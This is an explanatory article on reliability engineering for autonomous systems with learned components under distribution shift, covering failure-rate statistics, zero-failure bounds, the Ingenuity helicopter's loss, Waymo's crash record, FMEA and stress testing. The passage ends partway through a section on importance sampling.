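# Reliability engineering for autonomous systems with learned components under distribution shift

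## What does reliability mean for a learned component?

Reliability engineering is the discipline of stating, measuring and lowering the chance that a system fails over a given period under given conditions. Its methods assume that the conditions in which engineers gathered their failure data resemble those in which the system will operate. That assumption is less safe for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots, because many of them contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as explicit rules. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images is one example. Such a component can perform well on the data used to train and test it but badly on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between those training and test data and the data the component receives in use.

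Reliability here has the meaning given in the *reliability* entry of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary: the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. Those conditions include the item's mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), allows the interval to be expressed as calendar time, operating cycles or distance, provided that the unit is always clear. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, adds that the item's function needs an explicit definition.

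The simplest model has one number in it. Let λ be the failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of use, and suppose that it never changes. Cut a journey of length t into n short stretches. The chance of failing in any one stretch is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the stretches shrink, this approaches

R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the probability of no failure up to t. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the same formula, with a mean time to failure of 1/λ and a median of about 0.693/λ. A component that fails once per million miles on average has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 miles, since exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.990. It has only a 37% chance of completing a million.

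For functions that operate only on demand, such as emergency braking, a failure rate per hour is awkward, so engineers use the probability of failure per demand, p. If demands are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a brake that fails on one demand in ten thousand has about a 90% chance of surviving a thousand. If demands arrive d times an hour, failures occur at a rate of dp an hour. This rate depends partly on traffic, which determines d and which improvements to the brake can't change.

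### Three things a claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, but not whether it will do it dependably over a stated period.

Someone has to define failure before counting failures, and the definition can change the failure rate a great deal. In road tests of autonomous vehicles, a "disengagement" occurs when the automation stops driving, often because a human takes over. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) treat a disengagement as a failure in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. That is reasonable if the required function is to drive without help. If the required function is to avoid collisions, a prompt handover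 is a success, and the same log yields a much lower failure rate.

A failure rate also needs a denominator, which is the amount of use during which the failures occurred. Hong and colleagues judged that 72 of 126 reports in a public database of AI incidents could be related to reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. These figures show that failures can be serious, but not how often any system fails, because nobody recorded how much use produced the 72 events. Pan and colleagues say that the field in general rarely records how much systems are used, so failure counts usually cannot be converted into rates. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring use in miles driven for vehicles and in calls to the algorithm for a single component.

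According to Pan and colleagues, evidence holds only while the users, inputs, tools and other parts of the envelope stay "materially unchanged". Applying this condition requires knowing how large a change must be to count as material, and to determine that, we have to look at how a learned component fails.

### Random faults and design faults

Hong and colleagues list ageing, temperature, manufacturing variation and transient "soft errors" among the causes of failure in the hardware that runs AI systems. Two processors of the same make will usually fail at different times, and statistics collected on a thousand of them help predict failures in the next one. Engineers call these failures random faults.

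A design fault is a mistake in the design. Every copy has it from the day of manufacture, but it has no effect until certain conditions trigger it. Suppose a flight program divides by zero whenever altitude and airspeed take two particular values. The program will never wear out, and a second computer running the same code will fail in the same way at the same time.

We can put a probability on such a fault because we don't know which inputs will arrive, even though the program is either right or wrong for any given input. If the bad combination turns up once in a million flights, the program fails once in a million flights.

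A trained model resembles the flight program far more than it resembles the processor. Once training ends and its parameters are fixed, use does not degrade it. It fails on particular inputs: show it the same image of a pedestrian in a reflective coat and, unless its designers built in some randomness, it will make the same mistake each time. (The camera in front of it does age. A scratched lens is a hardware fault that reaches the model as a change in its inputs.)

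A programmer can check code against a written requirement, but many learned components have no such requirement, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of specifying, for a vision system, that an image contains a car. In practice, the training data serve as the specification. No data set can hold every possible combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples will get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not satisfy this assumption. Verification then relies on testing, and the results apply only to the situations tested.

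### The mix of situations

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system that works only on freeways, by day and in good weather. The operational profile is the probability distribution over the situations the system actually meets. It adds how likely each situation within the ODD is, which the ODD doesn't specify.

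Only the profile yields a failure rate. Divide use into conditions, let wᵢ be the share of use that falls in condition i, and let pᵢ be the chance of failure there. The overall rate is

λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Training determines the p's, and the operating environment determines the w's. Under the formula, a constant λ makes sense for a component that cannot wear out as long as the mix stays constant.

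Take a component that fails once per million scenes in clear weather and once per ten thousand in heavy rain, and suppose at first that 1% of scenes have heavy rain. In failures per million scenes, the overall rate is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 2.0

Now the operator moves the fleet to a wetter city, or the wet season comes, and heavy rain rises to 20% of scenes:

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 20.8

The failure rate has gone up about tenfold, even though the component is unchanged. The system is also still within its ODD if the ODD permitted heavy rain. Assuming scenes are independent, the chance of no failure in 100,000 scenes drops from about 82% to about 12%. In the dry city, half of all failures already came from the 1% of scenes with rain, which is easy to miss in an average. A change in weather alone was enough to produce a material change in the sense that Pan and colleagues need.

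The hundredfold gap between rain and clear weather is invented, but there is a general reason to expect such gaps. According to the National Academies, statistical learning achieves a low overall error by improving performance on common cases while allowing worse performance on rare ones. A learned component therefore tends to have its highest failure rates in conditions that were rare in its training data, and its overall failure rate tends to rise when those conditions become common. The Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with very different patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

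### Which shifts allow the old numbers to stand

The rain calculation reused two old failure rates and changed only the weights. Whether that is legitimate depends on what has shifted. We write x for an input and y for its correct answer.

In the rain example, wet scenes became more frequent, but the correct answer for each scene stayed the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The component's behaviour on any given scene has not changed, so weighting the old rates by the new frequency of each condition gives the right total, provided the conditions are defined narrowly enough. For example, heavy rain at noon and heavy rain at midnight may need separate rates.

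Class frequencies can change instead, as when a delivery robot moves from a suburb to a district with many more cyclists, who look much as cyclists did before. The error rate for each class carries over. If the robot missed one cyclist in five thousand in the suburb, it should miss the same fraction in the new district, but its failures per mile will rise because it encounters more cyclists.

The worst case for the old evidence is a change in the relation between x and y, often called concept drift. For example, if a city turns an ordinary lane into a bus lane without changing the road markings, the correct answer for the same image becomes "keep out", but the component still answers "drive here". Reweighting the old results won't help, because they are based on labels that no longer apply. Engineers need new labels for the affected scenes before they can say anything about the rate.

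The National Academies instead sort shifts by origin, which helps in finding them. Training data may have gaps in parts of the ODD. Developers often have to train on simulations of rare and dangerous scenarios, and the simulations may differ from reality. Rare cases may also become common, as with the hospital.

All of this assumes that engineers have at least a rough failure rate for each condition. (How much failure-free use is needed to support such a rate is a separate question.) They have no rate for a condition that nobody has tested. Suppose that snow covers the road in one scene in a thousand in the dry city and that the test set contained no snow. The component might handle snow perfectly or fail every time, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 2 and about 1,000 failures per million scenes. More testing in clear weather and rain will not narrow that range. Engineers can appeal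 only to smoothness, on the grounds that snow might be close enough to something in the training data. The Academies give reasons for caution about this. They expect a system trained on ordinary photographs of stop signs to have difficulty with the same signs under extreme conditions, and they show a grasping robot whose success rate drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.

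An ODD gives limited protection because many of these systems work in what the Academies call open worlds, where novel objects appear even inside the stated domain. The system may also fail to recognise these objects as novel.

### The loss of Ingenuity

Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that NASA sent to Mars with the Perseverance rover. Its designers planned up to five test flights over 30 days. It flew 72 times in almost three years, until a hard landing on 18 January 2024 broke its rotor blades.

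The Ingenuity helicopter had to navigate on its own because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. An inertial sensor measured acceleration and rotation, and the computer added up these measurements to estimate position and speed. Small errors accumulate in such a sum, so a camera corrected the drift by tracking visual features on the ground from one image to the next (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025, *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow*).

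*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, set out the design before the mission and includes all three parts of a reliability claim. A landing counted as a failure if the helicopter was moving sideways at more than 0.5 metres per second at touchdown. The envelope was fairly flat ground, with height variations of around 10% of the flight height. The evidence included 247 simulated flights in which the engineers varied wind, terrain, surface texture and sensor errors, and every plotted landing was comfortably within the limits. To handle random faults, the main flight computer could detect its own errors on each cycle, and an identical spare was ready to take over and land.

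The mission then went beyond its design limits, for a long time without harm. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) compares the design figures with results after 16 flights. The helicopter had flown as high as 12 metres, against a planned 5, and as far as 625 metres, against a planned 300. Flight 9 crossed an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes and ended with a position error of more than 38 metres, but the speed estimates, which matter most for landing, stayed accurate.

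By late 2023 Ingenuity had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few rocks. The team's chief engineer, Travis Brown, said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system had begun to have difficulty on flight 70 and that vision problems forced an emergency landing on flight 71. Flight 72 was to be a short vertical hop. According to *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began descending 19 seconds into the flight. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. Later photographs indicate that it touched down with high sideways speed. The investigators think it most likely that the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple and then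 pitched and rolled, and that the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades, which snapped.

Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data, and SpaceNews quotes him as adding that steep local slopes may have contributed. The favoured explanation, in his words, was that "lack of surface texture gave the navigation system too little information to work with." On that account, nothing had broken before the landing. The camera was working, and the spare computer would have received the same images of sand.

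Engineers wrote the navigation system's rules themselves rather than training a model to learn them. Grip and colleagues describe a system that picked out corner-like points with a fixed contrast test, tracked them by matching pixel brightness, discarded bad matches, and merged the rest with data from the other sensors in a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The problem of a sound component meeting conditions it was not designed for is therefore older than machine learning, and a long record of success does not remove it. The 71 earlier flights were weak evidence of how the system would perform over bare sand, because most of them were over ground with more texture.

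JPL's engineers knew that their system needed visible texture and nearly flat ground, so anyone planning a flight could check a picture of the terrain against that requirement. With a trained model, the corresponding requirement may come to light only after the fact. The National Academies mention a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs, which turned out to be unintentionally relying on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

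## How much failure-free operation shows that failures are rare?

Ingenuity survived 71 flights before the one that ended its mission. Even if all 71 had crossed similar terrain, they would have ruled out only loss rates above about 4% per flight. A run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound is inversely proportional to the length of the run. Showing that cars or aircraft fail as rarely as people want therefore takes a very long run.

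### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, such as a trip, and suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so

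n ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand trips takes about 3,000 trips with no failures, and a claim of at most one in a million takes about three million. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p trips, where p is the claimed maximum failure rate per trip. With that many trips, a system whose true rate exceeded p would have less than a 5% chance of failing at most once.

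Engineers call this a bound "with 95% confidence". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, this means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate lies below the bound. Calculating a probability for the rate itself also requires some belief, held before the test, about what the rate might be.

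### Human drivers as the benchmark

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the bound to driverless cars for RAND, a US research institute. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its developer would need

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

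without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover them. The answer also depends on how much confidence one asks for. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, and at that level about 64 million miles would do.

The 275 million miles is a minimum. It assumes no deaths, and it shows only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring the death rate takes much more driving, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths counted. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

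Showing an improvement is harder still when the improvement is modest. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ₁ × (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where 2.49 is the constant for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The gap between the two rates appears squared in the denominator, so the requirement grows very fast as the gap closes. If the car is 20% safer than people, the developer needs 11 billion miles. If it is 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

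The required mileage becomes manageable for more common events. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that an autonomous system matches that rate. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the best-known one: fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. Large fleets justify such a strict target. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

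Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A laboratory testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies it would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say budgets rarely allow more than ten. They also considered running the tests faster than real time, but flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and usually already takes up most of the computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up.

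Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same kind of trend for six experimental programs until each reached the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last necessary bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

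Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run says about the future if the observer brings almost no prior knowledge to it. Suppose that before the test every failure rate λ is equally plausible. At rate λ, the chance of surviving t₀ hours is exp(−λt₀), so after t₀ failure-free hours the high rates have lost most of their plausibility. Rescaled so that the total is 1, the plausibility of each rate is now t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at rate λ is exp(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives

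∫ t₀ exp(−λt₀) exp(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A thousand clean hours give even odds on the next thousand, and a 99% chance of surviving some period takes a clean run 99 times as long.

Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different answers. A common alternative, which favours low failure rates, gives 71% instead of 50%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such details are debatable, but no choice of this kind closes the gap of several orders of magnitude between what tests can show and what aviation requires.

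The remaining option is to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

In practice, regulators have avoided the calculation. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could give enough confidence. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support that figure, and the plant's designers must provide the remaining safety with separate protective equipment.

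### Starting from a partial belief

If prior belief matters so much, it should enter the calculation openly. But ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one, and when a test produces no failures, the result is very sensitive to the prior's exact shape. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less prior information.

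In their main example, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded and has no opinion about how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed. The claim to be supported is only that the car is no worse than a human driver, whose rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

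An infinite number of complete priors agree with that partial belief. The method selects the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. With no deaths on record, this worst prior has only two points:

- It places the whole 90% exactly at the company's target, which is the highest rate that the belief permits and so the one that gains least from a clean record.
- It places the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car ten times worse than a human driver would soon reveal itself, but a car that is very slightly worse makes the claim false while staying hidden for as long as possible.

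The update then weights each point by its chance of producing the clean record. After 69 million miles without a death, a car at the target has a 99.2% chance of such a record and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The weights become 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047, and

0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 0.95

So the assessor can claim 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the target would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

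This result depends largely on the prior. The 69 million miles raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. By the same formula, an assessor who began at 95% would need no miles. If the assessor said 90% but had grounds for only 50%, the same failure-free record would justify about 68% confidence in the claim. The classical calculation does not fully avoid this dependence either. Conservative inference requires about 275 million miles, RAND's figure, when the starting confidence is roughly 50%, so anyone who treats that figure as giving a 95% probability is reasoning as if hundredfold safety had started at even odds.

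Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief is now a stated number, and someone has to produce evidence for it. They suggest that the evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem with no learned component, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. The record of similar subsystems elsewhere would also count. The method cannot support a bound below the target that the assessor's belief was about, however much the vehicle is driven.

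This is a good reply for a vehicle with such a subsystem, provided the subsystem covers most of the ways the vehicle could kill someone. It is much weaker for the learned component alone. Nobody can yet prove that such a component's design is correct, so ninety per cent confidence in hundredfold safety would be very hard to justify. Assessors can use conservative inference to calculate exactly how much they must show by other means, but they still have to find those means.

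The most conservative, or worst, prior also depends on whether a death has occurred. After one death, the worst prior places the 90% at the lowest rate that the assessor considers physically possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the example, because a death is stronger evidence against that rate than against any higher one. Showing a rate of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles then takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. An engineer who kept using the worst prior for a clean record would get an answer that was too optimistic.

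### Four assumptions

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the failure rate, the software and the operational profile do not change. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that software updates and changing environments can violate these assumptions, although the models may still be useful approximations.

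Learned components easily violate the assumption that trials are independent, because a trained model repeats its mistakes and successes on the same input. A second drive down the same street in the same light therefore adds very little evidence. Suppose that trips come in groups of 100 so similar that the car would fail on all of them or none. Three million failure-free trips then count as only 30,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

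The failure rate stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, as the rain example showed. Butler and Finelli remark that a varying rate makes the problem harder, since testers would have to estimate it separately for each period of interest. The assumption developers break most often is that of a single software version, because they keep improving the product, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old operating record still applies.

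Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system receives in use. They add that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Under distribution shift, the assumption that the test cases are representative is the first to fail.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Suppose that a robotaxi operator has completed three million trips without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate is at most about one in a million. Now suppose that one future trip in 10,000 will take place in conditions that are missing from the record, such as snow. If q is the share of those trips, the weighted sum from the rain example gives an overall failure rate of

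(1 − q) × p_old + q × p_new

The record bounds p_old at 10⁻⁶. It contains no information about p_new, so the only guaranteed limit there is 1, which means failure on every trip. The bound on the whole is then

0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. A change affecting 0.01% of trips has made the guarantee a hundred times weaker. Extending the record to 300 million trips on dry roads would shrink the first term to 10⁻⁸ and leave the total at about one in 10,000.

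Three hundred failure-free trips in snow would bound p_new at 3/300, or 1%. The second term would then fall to 10⁻⁶, for a total of about two in a million. (Two bounds with 95% confidence each may have only 90% confidence jointly, so keeping 95% overall takes about a quarter more trips of each kind.) If the original three million trips had followed the future mix, around 300 of them would have been in snow anyway. A representative sample covers rare conditions in the right proportion, including those that no engineer thought to list. Testers can also deliberately oversample rare conditions and correct for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

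Hardly anyone expects the car to fail on every snowy trip. An engineer may well judge that it would fail on no more than 1% of them, which makes the overall figure about two in a million again. But the engineer has used judgement in place of data, and that judgement needs its own support, just as the assessor's 90% did.

The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues shows how the driving required after a move between cities depends on this kind of judgement. The car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for the 95% claim there. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, the claim holds there without further driving. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in city B. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than it needed in city A, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the car in city A. For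 city B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no more dangerous.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock made their calculations, no fleet could drive such distances. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them were on the road. Waymo, which runs robotaxi services in several US cities, now has enough cars on the road for some of the comparisons. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026.

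Over that distance, Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the rate was 0.01, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, or 95% lower. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault.

Waymo computes these figures itself, with 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes and about three serious ones. For these counts, the Poisson method gives intervals of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes and 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The top of the interval for serious crashes is about 14 times the bottom. Both intervals lie far below the human rates, but the size of the reduction in serious crashes is much less certain than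 the 95% estimate makes it seem.

Waymo evaluated its own product, so its results call for care, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash data come from reports that federal rules require Waymo to file, the company publishes the underlying files, and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. The choice of human benchmark matters more than the statistics. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it rightly compares them with the human rate for crashed vehicles. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about three-quarters lower.

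The zero-failure bound is useful again for serious crashes in individual cities. We calculated the crash counts in the table below from Waymo's percentages. The ceiling is the highest crash rate consistent with each record at 95% confidence.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Ceiling per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
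| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In the three areas with the most miles, the ceiling is well below the human rate. Austin only just passes, and one serious crash there would have raised its ceiling to about 0.23. Such a crash could plausibly be missing from the count, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Atlanta does not pass, even though it has no recorded serious crashes.

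Waymo (2026) had described Atlanta three months earlier as a clear illustration of consistent safety. Its cars had by then driven 5.4 million miles there without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. The Atlanta data were already sufficient to show a difference in crashes causing any injury, because these are common enough to count within a few million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer of them than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference.

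Deaths, by contrast, are too rare for Waymo's record to show parity with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has recorded. Even with no fatal crashes, that record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show parity, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities. Waymo says that it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it includes them in broader crash categories instead of reporting them separately.

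Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but reconstructing those crashes cannot reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

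For a city where Waymo has yet to drive, the argument has to rest on how similar its results have been across cities so far. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, says in Waymo's announcement that consistency across locations helps support the conclusions. She is right, and such consistency could justify high confidence that city B is no worse than city A. But the reductions in injury crashes range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and the record combines many software releases. None of the cities has much snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data include it, and the 271 million miles put no upper limit on the failure rate on snow-covered streets.

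## Can targeted tests and simulation establish a rare failure rate sooner?

Waymo's cars have driven through very little snow because they drive in whatever weather occurs. A developer who picks the situations can test a car in snow or fog every day, on a closed track or in a simulator, and skip the millions of uneventful miles in between. This can save a lot of time, but turning the results into a failure rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs in real use, which can't be learned from tests the developer picked.

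### Listing the ways to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a traditional way to decide what to test. Engineers take one component and write down each way it could fail, which they call a failure mode. For each mode they record the likely cause, the effect on the whole system, how anyone would detect the failure, and what control would prevent it or limit the harm. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems, with input drift and overconfidence among the modes. For a camera-based pedestrian detector, part of the analysis might look like this:

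| Mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in fog | Few foggy images in the training data | Car brakes late or not at all | Radar finds an object where the camera finds none | Lower speed in fog; more foggy training images |
| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | Poster or shadow shaped like a person | Sudden braking, and a possible crash from behind | Object vanishes after a few frames | Require several frames before hard braking |
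| Gives a wrong label with high confidence | Poorly calibrated confidence scores | Car predicts the wrong path for a cyclist | Confident errors on labelled test images | Recalibrate; slow down when sensors disagree |

Engineers often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The product is useful for deciding what to work on first, but it is not a probability.

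ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as seems to have happened to Ingenuity over bare sand. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Fog is a known hazardous scenario for the detector above, so engineers can change the design and test the change. Developers have to find unknown hazardous scenarios first, and under the standard they keep looking until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

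### Stress tests

Hardware engineers shorten tests by raising the stress. Some faults in chips develop through chemical processes that run faster when hot, and the Arrhenius equation gives the ratio of their speeds at two temperatures. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, an hour at 125°C ages a chip as much as 78 hours at 55°C, so six weeks in an oven can replace about nine years of use.

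Pan and colleagues describe three counterparts for AI systems. Testers can run more tasks per day, corrupt the input data, or make the environment harsher, for example with bad weather. A study by Faddi and colleagues (2025), which Pan and colleagues summarise, corrupted the data. Faddi's team trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with altered images at several chosen noise levels. One of their two attacks, the fast gradient sign method, replaces an image x with

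x + ε × sign(∇L)

where L is the network's error and ∇L is its gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the error. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in its own worst direction. The other attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this in smaller steps.

Faddi and colleagues counted the misclassified images while they retrained the network and fitted reliability growth models to the counts. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers find and correct faults. The models tracked defect discovery better when they included the noise level, the mix of attacks and the learning rate. Accuracy could fall and then recover during retraining.

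A test of this kind measures how fast a model deteriorates as its inputs get worse, and whether retraining helps. It doesn't give a failure rate in actual use, because image noise has no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation. Nobody knows how many miles of driving a thousand attacked images represent, and fog or dirt on a lens will rarely shift every pixel in the direction that most increases the model's error.

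### What the lists miss

A driving test for autonomous cars shows how much testers can find with a good list and what they miss. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an independent body should test each car on basic skills, much as an examiner tests a learner driver. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test in simulation to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

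The test covered 14 skills, including reacting to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the team took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public data set, graded each combination of gap and relative speed by how hard the tested car would have to brake, and concentrated on the harder combinations. A single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of tests, but crashed in only 2.6% of its unprotected left turns.

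A list of test cases can easily miss a failure. With fewer left-turn cases, Autoware might have passed. To certify a skill from a finite number of cases, Liu and colleagues also assume smoothness, meaning that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

The 14 skills cover crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, so a perfect score would still leave over a third of crashes unexamined. Lists of extreme situations can miss crashes that happen in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An FMEA examines one component at a time, so it can overlook errors that spread between perception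 modules. None of these lists gives a failure rate until someone adds how often each entry occurs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to add those frequencies. Suppose that dense fog makes up one scenario in 10,000, that the system fails in 1% of foggy scenarios, and that it never fails in any other. Its overall failure rate is

p = 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

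A tester who samples scenarios at random, in proportion to real use, estimates p as the share of n runs that fail. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

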